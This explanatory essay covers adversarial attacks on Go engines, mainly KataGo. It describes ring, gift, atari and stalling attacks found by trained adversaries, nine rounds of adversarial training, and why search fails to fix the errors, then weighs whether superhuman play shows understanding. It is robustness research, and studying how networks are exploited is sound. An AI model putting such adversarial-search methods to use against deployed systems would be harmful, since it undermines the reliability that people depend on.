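| Network | Ownership error | Games lost to the adversary | Accuracy on ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.58 | 70.4% | 59.2% |
| Mixed | 1.07 | 23.9% | 80.0% |

The mixed network clearly does better on these 24 positions, but they cover only a small part of the ways a ring can form. It was also the stronger player in ordinary games, which may account for some of the difference. It still lost almost a quarter of its games to an opponent that novices can beat.

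The failure can occur without self-play, just as it can occur without a purely convolutional network. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and also misjudged rings. With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may never explore certain mistakes. All of these networks probably saw very few endangered rings in training.

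### Rare in training, almost invisible in ratings

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1 percent of games naturally produce a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. At that rate, the million human games that Ju and colleagues used would contain fewer than a thousand examples. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years.

A network gains very little in training by judging ring-shaped groups correctly. Suppose the value output made the largest possible error in every position of one game in a thousand, predicting 1 when the result was −1. The squared error in that game would be 4, but the average over all games would rise by only 0.004. The actual increase would be smaller, because the ring is on the board for only part of the game.

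Self-play can reinforce the mistake. If White also rates Black's ring as safe, White has little reason to surround it. The ring survives, Black wins, and the result matches the network's faulty estimate. Correcting the estimate requires a game in which White happens to capture the ring.

Networks of this kind can learn to judge strange positions when their training includes them. Wang and colleagues found an example with their first adversary, which got KataGo to pass too early. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points when KataGo was about to lose by 86.3, an error of about 220 points. The adversary's network, which was based on KataGo's design but had trained on games like these, was typically off by less than two points at its next-to-last move. Training seems to affect how networks judge rings too. After Wu began starting a small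 fraction of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, the network's evaluations of many of them changed dramatically within two months.

The gap is almost as hard to find in match results. Suppose an engine wins 99 percent of its games against some opponent, and a weakness with rings makes it lose another 0.1 percent. The rating formula gives these leads:

without the weakness: 400 · log₁₀(0.99 / 0.01) = 798.3

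with the weakness: 400 · log₁₀(0.989 / 0.011) = 781.5

The difference between win rates of 99 and 98.9 percent is about 17 Elo points, less than half the margin of error in Wu's 400-game match against ELF OpenGo. Testers would need roughly 80,000 games with each version to distinguish the two rates reliably.

Even these small losses happen only when an opponent captures the ring. When a new version of KataGo plays an older one, both usually misjudge rings in the same way, so neither gains an advantage. The rating can therefore rise for years while the weakness remains.

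### Search relies on the same network

Both of the network's outputs steer the search away from the capture of a ring, even though the search should in principle reach that capture eventually and expose the network's mistake.

Suppose Black has only one move that saves the ring. The network already rates the ring as safe, so the saving move seems unnecessary and its policy probability is likely to be low. Trying the move in the search doesn't help much either. If the network's value is 0.97 after Black defends and 0.98 after Black takes some points elsewhere, the search prefers taking the points, even though the true values might be 1 (a win) for defending and −1 (a loss) for taking the points.

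The search would have to follow the attack to the end to discover this. But it also uses KataGo's network to choose White's moves, and the network is likely to give low probabilities to moves that surround a supposedly safe group. Suppose, for illustration, that the search gives a tenth of its visits to the correct continuation at each step. Then 50 visits out of 50,000 reach a capture three moves away, but only ten out of a billion reach one eight moves away. Real searches redistribute their visits as results come in, but a few bad results have little effect when thousands of other visits are evaluated as wins. For example, a thousand visits with a value of 0.98 and three with −1 still average 0.97.

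Wang and colleagues examined six short traps that had beaten KataGo at 1,600 visits, in which the ring was captured three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. They gave KataGo more time to find a winning move in each:

| Visits | Correct positions out of six |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 5 |
| 2.5 million | 6 |

Even when the trap is this short, an engine needs a lot of search to find an answer that a novice could find by counting.

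Leela's chess network usually evaluated a winning position correctly one move later, so search could quickly correct the initial mistake. KataGo's network can keep making the same mistake about a ring-shaped group for many moves.

### Ladders and other patterns that networks learn badly

Rings are an extreme case, but networks also struggle with ladders, which are among the first tactics beginners learn. Ladders are long, but each side usually has only one sensible move at each step, so a person can follow the zigzag with a finger.

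ELF OpenGo learned ladders slowly and never mastered them, despite its superhuman strength. According to Wang and colleagues, who drew on discussions with Wu, many Go programs have trouble with ladders. The problem is worst early in training and with few visits per move, but mistakes still occur with thousands. KataGo avoids it with a ladder input computed by conventional code.

To test how much their two networks had learned about ladders without such help, Ju and colleagues trained a probe on each to predict whether the threatened stones would escape. The ladder column in the earlier table gives the results. Undecided answers counted as errors, so the convolutional network's 59 percent does not necessarily mean it was barely better than guessing. But the gap of 21 percentage points between the two suggests that transformer blocks help networks recognize patterns that stretch across the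 board.

Networks have trouble with ladders even though ladders are common. Ju and colleagues extracted 1,655,000 ladder positions from the same human games that probably contained fewer than a thousand endangered rings. A network can learn even a common pattern poorly if judging it takes a long chain of steps. Rings also take a long chain of steps to judge, and examples of them are scarce.

Before the ring attack became known, Wu had dealt with several other weaknesses individually, an approach that works only for weaknesses somebody has already noticed. Programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured, and KataGo's liberty inputs reduce this problem. In the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated opening sequence associated with the professional Mi Yuting, some lines depend on unusual moves that self-play doesn't reliably find. Wu added a large collection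 of these lines to KataGo's training.

KataGo can also fail to carry out a simple plan if the plan is long enough. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining them all and capturing a large White group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect them immediately. When KataGo played both sides, Black still lost 40 percent of the games. The researchers suspect that the plan is hard for KataGo because a single missed reply loses the game.

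A more recent example involves rare patterns on a small part of the board. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih and colleagues (2025) examined a program that works out whether a group can live. Its network is small, with five blocks of layers, and was trained on 2.5 million self-play games that started from problems in a book. The full program solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known collection, each within five minutes.

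Two of the problems depend on *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones", and a close relative. A player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the space they leave behind and captures some of the opponent's stones in return. In one problem, Black can live, but after one move in the solution the network rated White's position at 0.99, an almost certain win. In the other, White can live by sacrificing three stones. The network gave the correct first move the second-highest probability, 0.11, but rated the resulting position at 0.99 for Black.

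Shih and colleagues suspect that ring-shaped groups were too rare in the training data. They propose testing this by adding more examples, but did not do so.

Search eventually corrected the mistake in both problems, moving the estimate for Black in the second from 0.99 to −0.95. This solver has advantages that KataGo lacks in a full game. It stops as soon as the group is certain to live or has been captured, so it can replace the network's estimates with definite results. It also works out which part of the board matters and ignores the opponent's moves elsewhere. Even so, it examined 46,557 positions to solve the first problem. An older version that could not reuse patterns it had already solved examined 522,342.

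## What happened when KataGo was trained on the failure

Wu had already added rings to KataGo's training before Shih and colleagues suggested adding rare shapes to their solver's training. The results help show what a network learns from such examples. If it learns the general concept, it should also resist attacks that use rings unlike the ones it trained on. If it learns only those particular shapes, an adversary that trains further should find others that still work.

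### Adding rings to self-play

Starting in December 2022, KataGo began 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions modeled on the adversary's games. It played both sides and learned from the results as usual, so nobody had to tell it the right moves. Go players online then found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged. Wu added these too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

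The original adversary eventually stopped winning. Beating an opponent that can't adapt is a weak test, however. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47 percent of its games. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against networks from December 2023 and May 2024. All of these adversaries use 600 visits per move:

| KataGo network | KataGo's visits | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the network's |
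|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift (no ring) | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% | 9% |

The compute figures for each new adversary include the training of the older one it started from. Adapting an existing adversary takes much less compute. Adapting one to beat the May 2024 network took 293 additional GPU-days, about 0.7 percent of the 41,511 used to train that network.

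The added examples worked against the attacks they came from. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network. Against the May network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits was 3 percent, down from 65. The gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But the next adversary built a longer and larger ring, and KataGo lost to it most of the time even with 65,536 visits.

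We can't tell from the table whether KataGo was becoming easier or harder to beat, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and from different starting points. The last adversary was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped its training, so it might have done better than 56 percent with more training. But the ring adversary that was trained against the December network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this was because the added examples had left fewer shapes that worked.

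Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand with the original attack, also learned the newer ones. According to FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the first of the new ring attacks, because KataGo kept defending in time. He finally won by disguising his last threat as an ordinary attempt to cut off some valuable stones at the ring's tail. KataGo let him capture the tail and played elsewhere, when it could still have saved the ring. The attack with the larger ring was easier, and he won on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

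### The gift attack

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo adds a stone to one that it already has inside a nearly dead enemy group, which lets the opponent capture both. In this simplified row of three points, O is KataGo, playing White, and X is the adversary:

```
                          1  2  3
Before the gift           .  O  .
White plays at 1          O  O  .
Black captures at 3       .  .  X
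White recaptures at 2     .  O  .
```

The last line is the same as the first. These games use positional superko, a rule that prevents endless loops by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. White therefore can't recapture immediately, and Black uses the extra turn to make an eye and bring the group back to life. White could have avoided this by playing at 3 instead of 1. Even without superko, White would gain nothing from the gift.

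In one of the published games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times. At move 344, the offer revives a dead group at the top of the board. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

The network's input marks moves that superko forbids, but the recapture isn't forbidden yet when KataGo offers the gift. Wu found that the network's raw outputs for these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. Similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves usually makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network generalized from those cases to the rare ones where the rule decides the outcome. Older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too, so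 the training on rings probably didn't cause the problem.

The mistake that the gift attack exploits becomes visible within two or three moves, so more search corrects it much more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. Pelrine could carry out the attack by hand only when KataGo used a single visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never made the mistake.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

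Wu's remedy used few ring positions, and he added new kinds only occasionally. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive version, starting with the 2022 network. In each round, they trained the network against a frozen adversary until the network's win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved network. Games against the adversary made up 18 percent of the network's training games, 225 times Wu's initial share, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

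The network quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against each adversary when it used 256 visits. It rarely reached 100 percent, even though these adversaries are weak players in general. After nine rounds, the final network could beat every adversary it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against the adversary from the end of the ninth round, which it had not trained against, and against two that they trained separately:

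| Adversary | Network's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New "atari" adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New "atari" adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New "stalling" adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| New "stalling" adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The atari adversary started from an early copy of the original adversary that had not yet specialized in rings, but training led it to rings anyway. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo builds a long ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. If the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the player connects at the other, so the joint is normally very strong. Another FAR AI page, *Iterated adversarial training*, describes a game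 in which the adversary threatens to split these joints one after another. KataGo connects each time, which uses up the ring's liberties. After the third connection, the adversary captures the whole ring.

The stalling adversary is named for passing on its first few turns. FAR AI's researchers don't know why this helps. The unusual number of stones on the board may cause the network to make mistakes, or passing may suit how the adversary plays away from the ring.

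These results are evidence that the network did not learn the general concept. It trained against one kind of ring after another and could still lose to the next. The attacks differed mostly in the size and location of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Some inner groups were alive, some were tiny, and others involved ko fights. Tseng and colleagues write that these differences don't change how hard the attacks are for a human to handle. In their main examples of ring attacks, a player can capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

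The researchers call their standard for this kind of failure human robustness. A program fails it if an ordinary skilled player could take over some of its decisions and consistently get a much better result. The player can't use hindsight and must understand why the moves are right, so a beginner who saves the ring by needlessly capturing stones that are already dead doesn't count. None of the defended programs is robust by this standard, since an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time.

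But the defense also made successful attacks weaker and increased the compute they required. The atari adversary needed only 500 GPU-days to win over 60 percent of its games at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had needed to start winning against the undefended network. Progress then slowed. After 1,401 GPU-days, it still won only 4 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had eventually won 97 percent at that level of search.

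More training might still have led to a breakthrough. The original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it found an attack that worked against deep search. The last adversary in the series had trained against at most 512 visits of search, yet it won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits. The defended network therefore still has weaknesses that deep search doesn't remove, and the question is how much compute an attacker needs to find them.

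Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Across the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train the network and 5,114, about 18 times as much, to train the adversaries. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but their method finds new attacks too slowly to build such a collection.

The defense probably weakened KataGo in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits for each side, the original 2022 network won 66 percent of its games against the final defended network, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Some of this loss may have other causes, because Tseng and colleagues also turned off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to simplify the experiment.

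### How many kinds of ring are there?

Tseng and colleagues treat the ring attacks as versions of the same trick, but Wu sees them as samples from an enormous family of different fights. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be in a race with them, with a group outside, or with both. Each group can have a different number of liberties, and ko fights can add more variations. An adversary that finds one combination KataGo misjudges can keep using it without exploring the rest.

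Wu points out that even human professionals who have studied capturing races all their lives misjudge some that have no rings. So it is unreasonable to expect a program that understands rings to judge every fight involving one correctly.

This explains why new adversaries keep finding positions that beat KataGo, but it doesn't fully explain why KataGo loses the easy ones. At the end of the atari adversary's attack, KataGo only has to avoid filling its own ring's last safe liberty, and it could capture one of several stones instead. A human who counts liberties can see this without having studied bamboo joints in rings. Wu agrees that KataGo misjudges some cases that humans consider simple. He thinks self-play covers ordinary capturing races well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings.

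He made a similar point in an interview published around March 2026, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but the fundamental problem is "still unsolved". People can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every combination. He said rings are also difficult because a common test for whether an eye is real can fail on them. Players check the four points diagonal to the eye. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the player to fill it. But in a group that loops around, two eyes that look false by this test can keep the whole group alive. This shape, the two-headed dragon, also surprises people at first.

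### Training on one famous problem

In 2019, Wu had used much more concentrated training to teach KataGo a single position. It was problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyoron, a collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves huge groups whose survival can depend on a single liberty, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. Earlier programs, including the KataGo network that Wu had finished training that June, failed at it almost completely.

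Wu trained KataGo for another week, starting from that network and using the same 28 graphics processors. According to his post on the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm, about 70 percent of the self-play games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games, to preserve KataGo's general strength. About one in six of the games that started from the problem began at its first move. The others began partway through variations that human analysts or KataGo had explored. Wu did not tell KataGo which moves or results people believed to be correct.

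KataGo learned the problem well. In the last few days of the week, it rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found, and it learned to distinguish fights that differed by one liberty. It also proposed three new moves along the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but with the new moves KataGo predicted that White would win by one or two. Early human study seemed to support these moves but was not conclusive.

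Neither the network's design nor its size therefore prevents it from learning an unusual, large-scale fight. But learning this one took 875 times the share of games that Wu initially gave to rings when he later trained KataGo on them, and all of those games were spent on variations of one position. Even then, KataGo was badly over- or underconfident in some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. The test was also easier in one respect, because Wu and his collaborators examined the problem that KataGo had trained on, while the ring adversaries searched for positions it had not seen.

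Wu's work on 9-by-9 Go had a similar outcome with a much larger set of positions. He fine-tuned a KataGo network on that board size for several months, and the training included many positions that KataGo had misjudged. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the fine-tuned network was much stronger on 9-by-9 boards than the networks from the main training run. Wu told Go Magic that it still made questionable judgments in many side variations, even though a 9-by-9 board has fewer than a quarter of the points on a standard board.

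For problem 120, Wu could give KataGo the starting position and let it explore from there, but nobody can list all the rings that an opponent might build. At the end of his 2019 post, he asked whether there was a more general method than training on individual problems to fix weaknesses in large fights and unusual shapes. The later experiments with rings have not produced such a method.

### KataGo in late 2026

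KataGo's main training run is still going. In July 2026, its training site listed more than 95 million training games, including about 133,000 from the previous week. If 0.3 percent of the weekly games started from rings and other special positions, that would be about 400 games a week. The strongest network with a reliable rating at that time was a large one that an outside contributor and the company ZhiziGo had released in April.

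A bigger change came over the summer, when KataGo released its first major transformer networks. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, the notes for a May release, had announced experimental support for training transformers, but the engine could not yet run them. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the analysis site has moved its servers to the strongest of the new networks. It describes the analysis as significantly stronger at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. By late August, KaTrain, a popular program for playing and studying with KataGo, included version 1.18.1 of the engine.

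As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published test of these transformer networks on ring positions. AI Sensei's remark about complicated fights doesn't mention rings. Ratings can't show how well the networks handle these positions either, because KataGo's rating games are only between its own networks.

Earlier experiments give some reason to expect the new networks to do better, but not to expect that the problem will be fixed. The mixed network that Ju and colleagues tested lost far fewer games to the original adversary than their convolutional one did, but Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost most of its games to an adversary trained against it. Neither network had trained on the ring positions that KataGo's training had added over the years. If the new networks learned from the main run's data, they would have both those examples and a design that may handle rings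 better. Finding out whether they can judge rings in general would require training a new adversary against them, because tests on familiar ring positions would show only whether they had learned the examples.

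## Does superhuman play show understanding?

By May 2024, KataGo had been learning from ring positions for more than a year, and it still lost most of its games to an adversary that built a larger ring. Some people conclude that KataGo doesn't understand Go. Others find this absurd, since no professional can beat it in an even game by ordinary play. Their argument is short:

1. A program can outplay the best humans only if it has the game's main concepts, such as liberties and living groups.
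2. Having a game's main concepts is understanding the game.
3. Therefore, a superhuman program understands its game.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Critics infer that KataGo lacks the concept of a living group because it loses rings that a novice could save. Their argument also relies on an unsupported assumption, that anyone who had the concept would get these cases right. Philosophers and psychologists were examining both kinds of inference long before anyone knew of the ring attack.

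### Skill without concepts

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could behave intelligently in every situation and have no intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one, and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, prints the next sentence, and continues in the same way. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

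Strong play doesn't strictly require concepts. A lookup table for Go would store the best move for every legal position. A program that used it would never lose a ring of stones it could save, but it would have no concept of a living group. Chess already has tables like this for endgames with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults them plays those endgames perfectly.

One objection is that nobody could build the full table. Block roughly estimates that an hour of conversation allows 10^1500 strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. This is fair for his purpose, but the argument about superhuman play concerns real programs, so the size of the table matters. A full-size Go board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. The 2022 KataGo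 network had trained on about 57 million games, or about 14 billion positions at 250 moves per game. After the opening, nearly every position is new to the network, so it must have learned rules that carry over from one position to another.

Superhuman play by a network of limited size is therefore good evidence that the network has learned general rules, but not that those rules are human concepts. Any rule that gives the right answers in ordinary games leads to the same rating. David Wu suspects that KataGo uses one such rule, which counts the same liberties repeatedly when a group closes into a ring.

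Another of Block's examples shows that a result can reveal little about its source. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so if Jones loses one game he wins the other. He always scores one point out of two, which is a grandmaster's result. An engine's rating is similarly ambiguous, because a good move may come from search rather than from a concept in the network.

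Block claims that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored answers, rule out intelligence. He doesn't require the processing to be humanlike, and thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information differently. He thinks his machine lacks a certain "richness", which might involve general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he can't say much more. KataGo doesn't obviously lack this richness, because it learned from its own games and doesn't replay moves its programmers chose. Block's argument weakens the inference from KataGo's rating to understanding, but it doesn't show that KataGo fails to understand.

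*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, rather than the nature of its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. KataGo's behavior also reveals a fault. The behaviorist definition that Block attacks requires sensible responses to all inputs, "whatever they may be", and KataGo doesn't respond sensibly to every Go position. So even if understanding is purely a matter of behavior, a rating doesn't prove it, because a rating covers only the positions that come up in rated games.

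### Is a missed ring a mistake or a missing concept?

In his 1982 book *The Varieties of Reference*, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a requirement for having thoughts at all. Clapp and Duhau (2011) examine this requirement in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*. Under the constraint, a person who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every other property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, that c is F, and so on. For example, someone who can think "this corner group is alive" and can think about a ring must also be able to think "this ring is alive".

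Misjudging a ring doesn't show that KataGo violates this constraint, because the constraint concerns which thoughts someone can have, not whether they are true. A player who calls a doomed ring alive has still applied the concept, but incorrectly.

Evans also held that having a thought requires knowing what it would be for the thought to be true, and this requirement is harder for KataGo to meet. A novice knows that a ring with one liberty comes off the board when the opponent fills it. If Wu is right about the repeated counting, we could say that the network counts liberties but gets rings wrong, or that it counts something else, which equals the number of liberties whenever a group isn't a ring. On the second description, the network never had the concept of a liberty, even when its answers were right.

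The games alone are not enough to decide between the two descriptions. KataGo can rate a ring as safe even when its input contains the correct count, so it may have the right number but give it too little weight. That would be a limit on how well it uses the concept rather than proof that it lacks the concept.

The verdict also depends on how strictly one reads the constraint. Clapp and Duhau say a precise version must specify three things: what counts as being able to have a thought, what having one involves, and how many related thoughts the person must be able to have. Evans's official position on the third is that the person must be able to have all of them, except category mistakes. Someone who can think that two is prime doesn't have to be able to think that Caesar is prime. This exception doesn't cover rings, because the rule of capture applies to them exactly as it does to other groups.

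But Evans conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that human thought only approximates, and other philosophers have weakened it. *The generality of particular thought* argues for replacing the strong version with a weaker one. According to Clapp and Duhau, Peter Carruthers requires only that a person be able to have some of the related thoughts. KataGo would pass that test easily, since its network evaluates ordinary groups of every size and shape. A version strict enough to exclude KataGo might exclude professionals too, because they misjudge some complicated capturing races. The important difference is that KataGo also misjudges easy cases, but the generality constraint doesn't capture this because it doesn't rank cases by difficulty.

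### Knowing more than behavior shows

A system can also fail for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers usually neglect this distinction when they compare people with machines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models.

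Firestone's examples come from infants and apes. Infants drop their toys, apparently because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object that floats in midair than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expect things to fall. Other failures persist even when the test is fairer. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

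Some machine errors look less strange when people do the same task. Image networks confidently label certain patterns of noise as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which no person would do unprompted. But a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same images and made them choose from the network's labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

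KataGo's failure is hard to explain in a similar way. Its network receives the whole board and can choose any legal move, so neither its input nor its output hides its competence. Lack of time explains part of the failure, since more search saves some rings. Leela's forgotten chess puzzles are a clear case of hidden competence, because a little search usually recovers a solution that the network had already found. But KataGo can still lose a ring with ten million visits per move, even though a human can count the liberties in seconds.

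A frozen network can't learn from its mistakes as a person would, but Wu gave KataGo a chance to learn by adding rings to its training. It still lost to new kinds of ring, which makes its weakness look more like Nim's trouble with grammar than like an infant's clumsiness.

Firestone describes one machine failure that he also considers deep. Nine convolutional networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still close to chance after a million. Firestone allows that some other test might still reveal the missing ability. A fair test rules out only some of the other explanations for a failure, and the case that the failure is deep gets stronger as fewer of them remain.

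### Understanding by degrees

Both sides have so far treated understanding as something a program either has or lacks, a view the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that competence without comprehension is common in nature. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds, though no termite understands the design. Dennett thought comprehension builds up gradually out of many skills that don't individually require it, rather than being a separate ingredient that makes skill possible.

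On this view, KataGo's handling of ordinary groups is a real and impressive competence. Whether KataGo comprehends living groups depends on what else it can do, such as recognize its own errors or apply what it knows to an unfamiliar shape. This view fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no, but the claim that KataGo "partly understands" is vague until someone explains how to measure partial understanding.

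Different measures give very different answers. Suppose a network judges 99 percent of ordinary groups correctly but only 30 percent of endangered rings, and that one endangered group in a thousand is a ring:

| How to score the network | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By how often each kind occurs | 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.30 | 0.989 |
| Each kind counts equally | (0.99 + 0.30) / 2 | 0.645 |
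| Worst kind only | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A rating resembles the top row. An adversary effectively uses the bottom row, since it can steer every game toward the kind of position where the network is weakest. Counting by frequency seems the wrong way to judge understanding. A student who can add any two numbers except those ending in 7 has an odd gap, and the gap would be just as odd if people rarely needed to add such numbers.

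### Why one test can certify a person but not a program

A high rating tells us a good deal about a human player's concepts. It would be very surprising if a professional Go player couldn't count the liberties of a ring of stones. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why the same inference can fail for a machine.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example or statement as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which

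if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A keystone is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the right concept. A machine has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly even though its interpretation of the concept, f, differs from the correct one, f*. The name comes from the sham villages that supposedly consisted only of facades.

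For example, suppose beginners make only two mistakes when counting liberties. Some include the diagonal points, and others count a liberty twice when two stones share it. Three stones in an L shape, away from the edge, have seven liberties. The first mistake gives 12 and the second gives 8, so a beginner who answers 7 must be counting correctly, and this one question is a keystone. A program that counts perfectly except on rings, where it counts every liberty four times, would also answer 7, but it would answer 16 for a ring with four liberties.

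Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests of a machine if the machine could interpret a concept in exactly the same ways as people could. It is enough that every way the machine could misunderstand the concept is also a way a person could. Without that guarantee, a machine can pass the test and still have the wrong concept.

Professional strength in a human is good evidence of understanding liberties, because a person with a mistaken idea of them would apply it to ordinary groups too and lose too many games to become a professional. KataGo's mistake affects only rare shapes, so it barely lowers its rating, which still predicts results in similar games well. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about exams, noting that a model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of questions should do about as well on another sample. The ring adversary beats KataGo by steering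 the game into positions outside the range on which the rating was based.

Their experiments tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example, and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 27 percent of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in one, and then recognized that its own words didn't rhyme. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the rates may be out of date, but the definition doesn't depend on them.

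The definition is very strict. A single wrong answer makes f differ from f*, so a careless slip counts the same as a missing concept, and few people would fully understand anything. Firestone's distinction between slips and errors that persist in good conditions helps here. KataGo's errors on rings are systematic enough that the definition's strictness is only a minor concern in its case.

### In defense of the engines

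People make systematic mistakes too. Two equal lines look unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, even after you have measured them. Nobody concludes that people lack the concept of length. Firestone describes a closer parallel, in which researchers added a model of the human retina to image networks and then altered a picture of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. The altered picture also fooled people who saw it briefly.

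A person who doubts their eyes, though, can measure with a ruler and will accept the result. KataGo's nearest equivalent is search, which relies on the same network that misjudged the ring. The illusion therefore shows that someone can have a concept and still make a persistent error, provided they can use the concept to overrule it. With enough search, KataGo overrules its error for some rings, but not reliably.

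Defenders can also object that critics overestimate humans. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", a bias in which people judge machines or animals against an inflated idea of human competence. Comparing KataGo with an imaginary professional who never blunders would show this bias, but the comparison involving rings of stones requires only the skill of an ordinary amateur.

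A more serious objection is that a human champion might show equally embarrassing weaknesses against an opponent that had trained for a million games against a frozen copy of them. No human has ever faced such an opponent. In an online discussion of the ring attack, one participant imagined running this kind of search against a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Another expected it to find flaws, but only ones that a very strong grandmaster could exploit.

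Nobody can run that experiment, but several other Go engines also misjudge rings, so the weakness isn't specific to one frozen network. This doesn't show that humans lack similar weaknesses, since nearly all of us are subject to the same illusions. But the objection relies on a frozen copy, and a person who lost two games in this way would start to wonder what they had misunderstood. An engine with fixed weights can't do that during a match, and on many accounts, being able to notice and repair a misunderstanding is part of understanding.

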